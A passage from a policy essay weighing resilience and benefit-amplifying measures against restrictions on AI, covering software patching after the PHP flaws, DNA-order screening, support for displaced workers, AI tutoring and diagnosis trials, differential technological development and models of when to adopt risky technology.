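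Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle this, because many of the most attractive targets had installed the fix early. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credits secrecy but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. They were still dangerous. The head of Trail of Bits, another security firm, says the firm has an unpublished attack that works on ordinary servers. The danger also remains, because about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix, according to an estimate by the security company Cisco Talos that Greig cites. Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 use versions too old to receive the fix.

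Two defenders reported the same problem on the same day, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too. Suppose that each week there is a 5% chance that an attacker discovers a flaw that defenders are still repairing. PHP's developers took about ten weeks, so the chance that an attacker would find it before they finished was

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If AI doubles the attackers' weekly chance to 10%, the figure rises to 65%. Defenders would have to halve the repair time, to five weeks, to bring it back to 41%. When both sides get better at finding flaws, the outcome depends more on how fast defenders can repair them.

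### What Project Glasswing does for defenders

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners got access to the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own code, and had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. The project relies on deciding who gets a powerful model first, so it combines resilience with a mild, temporary form of non-proliferation.

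Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself and reports them to the maintainers. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But people had checked only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws that Anthropic had found by October.

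Repairs are further behind. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 217 are marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since September. The 217 fixes are less than 4% of the 6,000 checked findings, which is a fairer comparison because maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about.

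These figures leave out what may be the most useful part of the project. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Those companies have paid staff, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have only an hour on Sunday evening, and false alarms take up some of that time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, according to VulnCheck. The PHP security team published 15 flaws between July and October, but also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

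Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. Most of these organisations didn't write the software they use, so a list of its flaws would help them little. They mainly need people who can install fixes quickly and keep services running if something breaks.

### Patches that cause outages

Fixing flaws quickly has its own risks. In November 2026, Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted in the article, says emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

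If each fix has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 60 a month has about a 6% chance of at least one outage that month, while one that installs 1,200 has a 70% chance. Defenders can't safely install only the fixes that matter, because they don't know in advance which flaws attackers will use. Attackers are known to have used just 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. Waiting until a fix is fully tested has also become riskier, because attackers use AI to work out the flaw from the published fix.

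Several large outages that month drew attention to the problem, but the evidence that patching caused them is weak. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed PHP patches for an outage at the National Security Agency, but the agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. This shows that a fix can cause an outage, but not that Microsoft rushed the fix because AI had found a flaw. The government found no sign that the outages were connected.

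Organisations can reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few machines first, keeping the old version ready, and practising how to work without the system. These measures cost money, and they help just as much with an ordinary programming mistake.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need to buy supplies, possibly including DNA. Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of genes from dangerous viruses and bacteria and genes for toxins. If the software finds a close match, an expert checks whether the sequence is hazardous, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. It can then fill the order, ask for more information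 or refuse.

Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. It is also relatively easy on legitimate users. A virologist may have to send some paperwork, but doesn't lose access to an AI model.

Screening of DNA orders is far from complete. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who follow a common screening standard, say they make up about 80% of the market. Other companies may screen less carefully or not at all, which lets them charge less. Companies generally don't see one another's orders, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site. In 2024, Rey Edison, Kevin Esvelt and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the screening with the FBI's approval. They sent disguised orders for parts of a dangerous virus to 38 companies, and 36 filled them.

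AI can also make screening harder. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in Science in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The episode is encouraging because well-meaning researchers found the weakness first, and only a few software makers had to fix it.

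At the start of 2026, no major producing country legally required every seller to screen. The US government had announced in 2024 that recipients of federal research money would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, an executive order called for a replacement policy within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. British guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory in the EU, but such proposals can take years to pass. Voluntary screening works poorly here because an attacker only needs to find one company that doesn't take part.

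The value of guarding the later steps also depends on how many of them AI makes easier. Suppose that an attack has four steps and an amateur has a 10% chance of completing each, or 1 in 10,000 overall. If AI raises the chance to 50% for two of the steps, the overall chance becomes 1 in 400. Better controls on materials and equipment might halve the chance at each of the other two, which gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

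That is a big improvement on 1 in 400 but still more than six times the original risk. If AI could also teach the practical laboratory skills that Kapoor and Narayanan count among the remaining obstacles, the controls would have to be much better still. This is a good reason to test what novices can do with each new model and to keep the developer's safeguards.

### Support for people who lose work

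For people who lose their work, resilience means being able to pay their bills and find something else to do.

Call centres are an early place to look for such losses. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

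The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its industry association says that contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Both figures could be right, because the Philippine one includes office work other than answering phones, and companies in rich countries may be automating some calls while sending others to cheaper countries. If so, pressure to cut costs could be creating jobs for Filipino workers now and could eliminate them later.

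Governments often promise retraining, but its record is mixed. In a large American experiment, Fortson and colleagues (2017) found that offering job seekers money for training didn't raise their earnings within 30 months, although help from employment counsellors did. Hyman (2018) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, so he could compare similar workers whose access to help depended largely on luck. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Katz and colleagues (2022) found larger earnings gains, of 14% to 39% in the year after training, from programmes that prepare people for particular industries with known demand. These programmes select applicants carefully, so the results may not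 apply to everyone who is laid off.

AI makes it harder to know what to train people for. A call-centre worker who learns bookkeeping may be preparing for another job that software will take over. Income support doesn't require anyone to predict which jobs will last. One version, wage insurance, pays part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. Under the American trade programme, workers aged 50 and over could get half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $40,000 a year to $30,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself.

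The trade programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress didn't renew it. A similar programme for AI would also need a better way to decide who qualifies. Officials had to determine whether foreign trade had caused each group's layoffs. It would be even harder to establish that AI caused layoffs at a company that adopted new software, lost a customer and moved an office in the same year. Helping everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would be simpler but would cost more. Neither approach would do much for a laid-off worker in Manila if the profits and tax revenue from automation are in California.

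### Why resilience is underfunded

Resilience is underfunded partly because the costs and benefits go to different people. Suppose that $10 million of security work on PHP would save 100,000 companies that use it $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. No company has a reason to pay for the work by itself, although together they would get their money back ten times over. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has asked the companies that run on PHP to fund its security work. Hospitals and DNA companies face a similar problem, because most of the people they would protect aren't their customers.

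Success is also hard to see. If October's patches prevented thousands of break-ins, nobody can name the websites that would otherwise have been compromised, although everyone could see that the banks were offline. A minister whose spending prevents attacks for ten years gets little credit, and may have to justify the expense to a successor who thinks the danger was exaggerated.

Governments are slow too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience needs legislation, money, early warnings and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government isn't known for doing these things well. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because a president can often act alone, and it is more satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. They add that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency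 rules and legal protection for safety researchers.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) judged current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested. Large software companies have become much better at finding flaws in their own products, while many schools and hospitals are still poorly defended. Tests like the MIT group's DNA orders are valuable because they reveal a failure before an attacker does. Governments could run many more, for example by having a hospital work without its computers for a day, or by checking how long a region's power companies take to install an urgent fix.

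Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restrictions, but their own account of American government gives little reason to expect enough resilience in time. They answer that weak government is no argument for non-proliferation, because a single breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat non-proliferation, and the damage would be worse in a society that hadn't prepared. That is a good reason to start preparing now, but a weaker reason to give up a restriction that would delay a dangerous capability by six months, provided that somebody uses that time to fix the software, screen the orders and train the staff.

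## Amplifying the benefits

Mitigation-first also means getting more good out of AI. "Amplifying the benefits" can mean speeding up adoption so that useful tools reach the people they could help, distributing the gains more fairly, or favouring technologies that protect over technologies that endanger.

These aims can conflict. A government that buys AI tutors for every school may speed up adoption but widen the gap between strong and weak pupils. A company that gives away a powerful biology model spreads the model's benefits widely, but someone who downloads it may want to make a weapon.

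### Favouring technologies that protect

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea *differential technological development* in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined it as trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, because no ban can be perfectly enforced. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. For example, they can try to get vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ready before anyone develops new biological weapons.

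The order matters because people are exposed for as long as the threat exists without the defence. Suppose that a tool for designing pathogens will arrive in 2030 and an adequate defence in 2036, with a 2% chance of disaster in each year between. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4%.

Bringing the defence forward by two years and delaying the tool by one would halve the gap to three years and reduce the chance to 5.9%. But if faster science brought both forward by two years, the gap would still be six years and the chance 11.4%. Speeding up everything is therefore a different policy from speeding up the defence relative to the tool, even though both produce the defence sooner.

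*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to research funding and regulation. It describes three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the damage. Safety technologies, such as the safety valve on a boiler, make the risky technology itself less dangerous. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, and they matter most for harms like carbon dioxide emissions, which an engine produces even when it works perfectly. The approach requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and to speed up or delay its arrival, and the paper concludes that both are sometimes possible. It presents the approach as one consideration among several. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but makes the same basic argument.

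Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates a related idea called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes it as building technologies that shift the offence–defence balance towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. His examples include air filtering, pocket devices that detect a virus in the air, and vaccines with open-source instructions.

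Buterin's rule about central authorities would exclude some technologies that Bostrom favoured, such as surveillance, which Bostrom thought worth pursuing because it makes regulations easier to enforce. Buterin worries that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. The two also differ on slowing technology down, which is half of Bostrom's definition. Buterin thinks this can work in some cases but not forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

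Buterin has since moved somewhat closer to Bostrom's position. The criticism he found most compelling was that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before the protective technologies are ready, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technologies. He would start with legal liability, mainly for users but possibly also for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic damage. Liability for owners would encourage better security, but it could also leave a small hospital paying for an attack by somebody else's AI. If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

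### When one capability does both

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country's cities but could also make that country more willing to strike first, because it would fear retaliation less. Some people told Nielsen that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive, since they might help humans keep up with AI. Others were just as sure that they are offensive, because companies or governments could use them to control people.

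The most awkward example comes from Bostrom's own paper, which lists superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks) among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it would help reduce other dangers. Nielsen suspects few people would classify it that way today, but he has come to find it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop good enough defences.

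Ordinary AI models already have this problem, since the skill that found PHP's flaws for defenders would also have found them for attackers.

Funders and developers can partly address the difficulty of separating defensive capabilities from offensive ones. A funder can still choose applications, such as air filters or the screening of DNA orders, that do very little to help an attacker. A developer can give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of building technologies that work only when used for defence. That would rule out many misuses, but a missile shield nearly meets that condition and can still encourage an attack. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds regularly reassess each technology. He finds existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, fairly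 clear to classify, but the long-run effects of new ones much harder.

These replies work well for particular products but help much less with the decision to train a more capable general-purpose model, which could be useful to virologists, programmers and thieves. For now, differential technological development is a better guide for a government choosing which research to fund than for a company deciding whether to build its next model.

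### Helping useful tools spread

Regulation can speed up adoption as well as slow it down, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 2000, the US ESIGN Act made electronic signatures and records legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. Small drones were in a legal grey area until the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly, and businesses found new uses for drones. Drones were also getting cheaper and better, which probably contributed to this growth.

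It is similarly unclear who pays when a doctor follows an AI model's bad advice or ignores its good advice. Even a rule that made hospitals liable might speed up adoption, because a hospital that knows what it is liable for can insure itself.

Governments can also invest in things that make AI more useful, such as training, public data and a reliable electricity grid. Narayanan and Kapoor expect private companies to underinvest in them because others can benefit without paying. For example, an employer who trains its staff to use AI well may lose them to a competitor that didn't pay for training.

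In *Regulating AI*, the economist Jason Furman proposes making it easier to build data centres and power supplies, and replacing the many state AI laws with federal rules. He wants existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, and to compare its performance with that of the people who now do the work rather than with perfection. Waymo's cars do very well by that standard on city streets. Overriding state laws is riskier, because it could remove protections such as California's rules for companion chatbots, and Congress might not replace them.

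Governments can be too quick or too slow to use AI themselves. New York City launched a chatbot, evidently without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law. But people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare, and an agency that offers nothing of its own has no control over the answers they get.

### What the tutoring trials found

People can have access to a tool without benefiting from it. AI tutors are well suited to studying whether a tool helps its users, because researchers can give a tutor to randomly chosen classes and compare their results with those of the other classes.

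Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random within each school and grade, used a Gemini tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked in pairs with the tutor, and the teacher then led a discussion. The classes with the tutor gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

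*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes the gain as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies students typically gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the comparison partly reflects how little students in poorer countries usually learn. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside organisation to write the tests and to score them without knowing which students had used the tutor. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of working in pairs on a computer.

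Stronger students benefited more, with the gain rising by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in starting level. If the relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, while a student who started one above gained about 0.45. Google acknowledges that new educational tools often widen gaps, and wants later versions to do more for students who start behind.

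The results in Tennessee were much weaker. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study of 18 middle schools. Students in randomly chosen grades spent their remedial mathematics sessions on the learning website Khan Academy, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Over a school year, their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations compared with students in ordinary remedial sessions, many of whom used other software. Earlier research would predict about the same gain from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

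Most students did not use the AI tutor Khanmigo much. Although 96% tried it, the typical student wrote to it on a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students.

The programme was still good value, at about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. If it costs $3,000, each tenth of a standard deviation costs $1,000, compared with about $21 for the Tennessee programme. But a school can't match the larger gain from tutoring by buying more of the software.

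Access to an AI tutor lowered students' final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., October 2026) reports this result from a trial across 30 instructors that compared sections of the same course.

One possible explanation is that students let the AI do their thinking. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided the harm.

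But other university trials found clear gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 students preparing for an exam. Students with unlimited access to the tutor did better than those who had to read the textbook first, so restricting a tutor doesn't always improve learning.

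The bad results are probably not due to weak models. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. How a class uses the tutor probably matters more. Teachers planned every lesson in Sierra Leone, and instructors designed the tools in the 19-university trial. In a smaller experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues got their most encouraging results when they built the AI's help into exercises that students had to master. The trials differ in too many ways to prove which feature made the difference. However, an education ministry that counted only how many students had tried the tutor would have mistaken the Tennessee trial for a success.

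### From a correct diagnosis to a healthier patient

Medicine has a similar gap between what AI can do and what people gain from it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. In Microsoft's first test of the system, reported in June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the AI scored 85.5% on very hard cases from the same journal, and physicians working without reference materials scored about 20%.

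These are large differences, and the result on emergency cases matters more for most patients because few of them have a disease that would interest a medical journal. But a patient gains only if the better diagnosis leads to better treatment. On the emergency cases, the AI would correctly diagnose 33 more patients in every hundred. Suppose that physicians accept its advice for 60% of those patients, that the new diagnosis changes the treatment for half of the remainder, and that the new treatment helps half of those. The number of patients who benefit is

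33 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 5.

Helping five more patients in every hundred would be a very good result, though five is far fewer than 33. Some patients would also do worse, because physicians would sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis on the AI's advice.

Real patients also forget symptoms, and a test result that a simulation provides at once may take a week. The sepsis tool looked accurate until hospitals used it, so we shouldn't assume that such differences are minor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the only sure way to measure an application's usefulness is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. MAI-DxO could be tested in a trial that gives the system to some physicians but not others and compares deaths, complications and unnecessary procedures among their patients. Even if the trial succeeds, hospitals and clinics will need to connect the system to their records,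 pay for the extra tests, and have enough specialists and the right drugs to treat what it finds if they are to benefit much from it.

### Who gains and who pays

A tool that does more good than harm overall may still harm some people. Economists often judge such changes by the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose that AI translation saves a million customers $50 a year each and costs 1,000 translators $20,000 a year each. The customers gain $50 million and the translators lose $20 million, so the change passes. Even if collecting and distributing the money wastes 30 cents for every dollar that reaches a translator, full compensation costs $26 million and leaves the customers $24 million better off.

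The change passes the test even if nobody compensates the translators. The case for mitigation-first has the same weakness, because it compares total benefits with total harms. To compensate the losers, somebody has to identify them, estimate their losses and collect the money from the people who gained. No government could send a bill to every customer who saved $50, so in practice the money would have to come from general taxes or taxes on AI companies.

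Furman prefers broad measures, such as wage subsidies and more progressive taxes and transfers, because regulators can rarely predict which advances will replace jobs. But a translator who loses $20,000 a year and gets $3,000 from a general programme has not been compensated in any ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger safety nets, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which AI has already harmed.

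Money is a poor remedy for some harms. A settlement may help parents whose child died after using a chatbot, but neither the money nor better exam results for other children can make up for the death. The most a government can do about such harms is prevent as many as possible and avoid imposing the risk on people who get nothing in return.

How the risk is shared also matters. Suppose a city's robotaxis reduce yearly road deaths from 100 to 20. A few of the 20 might have survived with human drivers, but most people would accept the change if it lowered everyone's risk. It would be much harder to defend if all 20 were cyclists, whom the cars detected badly, and only 10 cyclists a year had died before, because it would have doubled cyclists' risk to make everyone else safer.

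Furman goes further and argues that AI shouldn't have to match human performance at first, because it has more room to improve. For cars, that could mean more injuries now in exchange for safer roads later, and the people injured may not live to benefit. The city in the example can limit the number of robotaxis until the company shows that they detect bicycles reliably, which is better than compensating the cyclists' families.

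## When to act: harms that are unknown early and entrenched late

A city can cap the number of robotaxis until they detect bicycles reliably, and this causes little disruption while few people depend on them. The same cap would cause far more disruption after residents had sold their cars and bus companies had cut their routes. But until robotaxis are common, there may be too few crashes to show that cyclists are at risk. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that this problem makes technology in general hard to control.

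### The Collingridge dilemma

A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote Collingridge on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

A technology becomes hard to control because people reorganise their lives and businesses around it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. A company that automates its accounts may lose the staff who knew how to do them by hand. Competition adds to the problem, since rivals tend to improve the same design instead of looking for alternatives. Overconfident experts also add to the problem. Genus and Stirling mention Collingridge's example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit for safe exposure. This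 mistake probably helped leaded petrol go unchallenged for so long.

Collingridge didn't think that better forecasting would solve the problem. He wanted people to choose technologies that are cheap to correct, with low fixed costs, many small units instead of a few large ones, and alternatives still available. This flexibility usually costs something. Suppose that a school can rent an AI tutor for $100,000 a year on a five-year contract or $120,000 a year on annual contracts. The long contract costs $500,000 whatever happens. If there is a 30% chance that the school will want to stop after the first year, the annual contracts cost, on average,

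0.7 × $600,000 + 0.3 × $120,000 = $456,000.

The flexible option is cheaper as long as the chance of wanting to stop is above about 21%.

Regulators' record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that the tension is real but not disabling. Regulators have done well when a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a fairly small number of competent organisations could build in several layers of protection. They have had more trouble with broad capabilities that are hard to define and with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology. AI raises both familiar problems and ones that depend on people's responses. AI-written phishing is a familiar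 crime, but a chatbot's effect on children's learning depends on how they and their teachers use it.

### Chatbots in schools

Los Angeles schools banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City schools blocked it on their devices and networks in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). New York was worried about cheating, according to *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023). So the first half of the dilemma, that harms are unknown early, doesn't describe cheating well, because officials foresaw it within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But they couldn't know whether students who used chatbots would learn less.

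By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor wanted to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was considering more permissive rules. New York's ban had lasted about four months, which is too short to test a chatbot's effect over even one school year.

Students' use then grew quickly. In Pew Research Center surveys, 13% of American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*. In a survey Pew published in February 2026, 54% used chatbots for schoolwork (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*). The latest figure includes chatbots other than ChatGPT, so comparing it with the earlier ones somewhat overstates the growth.

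Evidence about learning arrived after most of this growth. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) mentions several recent studies suggesting that chatbots may hinder critical thinking and learning, although the tutoring trials show the effect varies greatly with how a class uses them. In a RAND survey covered by MeriTalk's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026), 67% of students said using more AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Yet the share who used it for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. A worried student still has a reason to use a chatbot if classmates are getting better marks with one.

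In September 2026, both districts restricted AI again. New York's one-year moratorium bars generative AI tools for students from preschool to 8th grade and allows small pilots in high schools. It affects nearly 600,000 children, about two thirds of the city's pupils, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Campaigners had wanted a five-year moratorium. One of them said in Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026) that banning phones from schools had taken more than ten years and "we can't afford that again".

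Nearly four years after ChatGPT came out, schools could therefore still act, but only on part of the problem. Nearly half of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork told Common Sense Media that their school had blocked an AI tool, and most of those teenagers switched to a personal device. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, describes turning off generative AI for a whole district as very difficult and maybe impossible. AI is much more entrenched in homework than in lessons. Schools can get around some of this by changing what they control, for example by having students write more of their essays in class.

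The moratorium could also help the city find out how AI affects learning, but it covers every younger pupil at once, so the city's schools have no pupils of the same age to compare them with. Officials would have learned more by letting a few randomly chosen schools keep the tools.

### How long to wait

Economists have tried to work out when it is worth waiting to adopt a new technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use chatbots in secondary schools as an example of a technology that may be impossible to withdraw once people discover it is harmful. In their model, each sector, such as education or banking, can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses.

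At first, nobody knows whether a new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some can't go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. A sector that waits to adopt the technology loses some output but avoids the damage if a disaster happens, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt first and the others should follow as confidence grows.

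A sector should adopt only if its potential damage, δ, is below a threshold L, which the model defines by

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − exp(−q))/(μλη) − exp(−q)/(ρ − gO).

The damage δ and the threshold L are both yearly amounts, measured in units of the new technology's quality. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector; output is α times the technology's quality | 1 |
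| exp(−q) | The old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's; q is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old | 0.5 |
| ρ | Discount rate, or how much less society values output for each year it has to wait | 0.05 |
| gO | Yearly growth in the old technology's quality | 0.01 |
| gN | Yearly growth in the new technology's quality | 0.03 |
| μ | Current probability that the technology is the kind that leads to a disaster | 0.2 |
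| λ | Hazard rate: the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes if the technology is that kind and it hasn't struck yet | 0.05 |
| η | Probability that a sector using the technology can't switch back | 0.5 |

With these numbers, the right-hand side is

0.5/0.005 − 0.5/0.04 = 100 − 12.5 = 87.5,

so L = 1 + 0.02 × 87.5 = 2.75. A sector should adopt now if a disaster would do yearly damage of less than 2.75 times its output with the new technology.

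A sector exactly at the threshold shows why. Adopting doubles its output from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5 this year. The chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If that happens, the sector loses the old technology's future output, worth 12.5 today. It also suffers damage that exceeds its new output forever, and that excess is worth 1.75/0.02 = 87.5 today. The expected loss is 0.5% of 100, or 0.5, which cancels the gain.

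Faster progress lowers the threshold L, which falls to 1.875 if gN rises to 0.04. One reason is that the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A yearly loss that starts at $1 is worth $50 today if it grows at 3% and $100 if it grows at 4%. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. If damages were spread evenly between 1 and 5 across sectors, the share of sectors that should adopt now would fall from 44% to 22%.

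This result has limits. The example keeps today's gap in quality fixed, but faster progress also widens the gap over time, which can favour adoption for a while. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster progress is a reason to adopt earlier.

Reassuring evidence has a large effect in the other direction. Halving μ to 0.1 raises L to 4.75, and 94% of the sectors should adopt. But if the only evidence is the absence of a disaster, halving μ takes about 16 years. Good safety tests could do it much sooner, which is a strong argument for funding them.

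Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with somewhat different numbers and find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. I wouldn't read these as forecasts. Their 20% chance of disaster is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress how uncertain the inputs are. The model also requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, so it can't describe the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

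The conclusion depends heavily on irreversibility. If the chance of getting stuck were 10% instead of 50%, L would be 10.75 and every sector in the example should adopt at once. A government can therefore allow earlier adoption if it keeps the old way of working available, for example by making hospitals practise without their AI systems. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that preventing misuse can also make faster adoption the better policy, which a supporter of mitigation-first would say is the purpose of safeguards.

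### Why sector rules beat uniform ones

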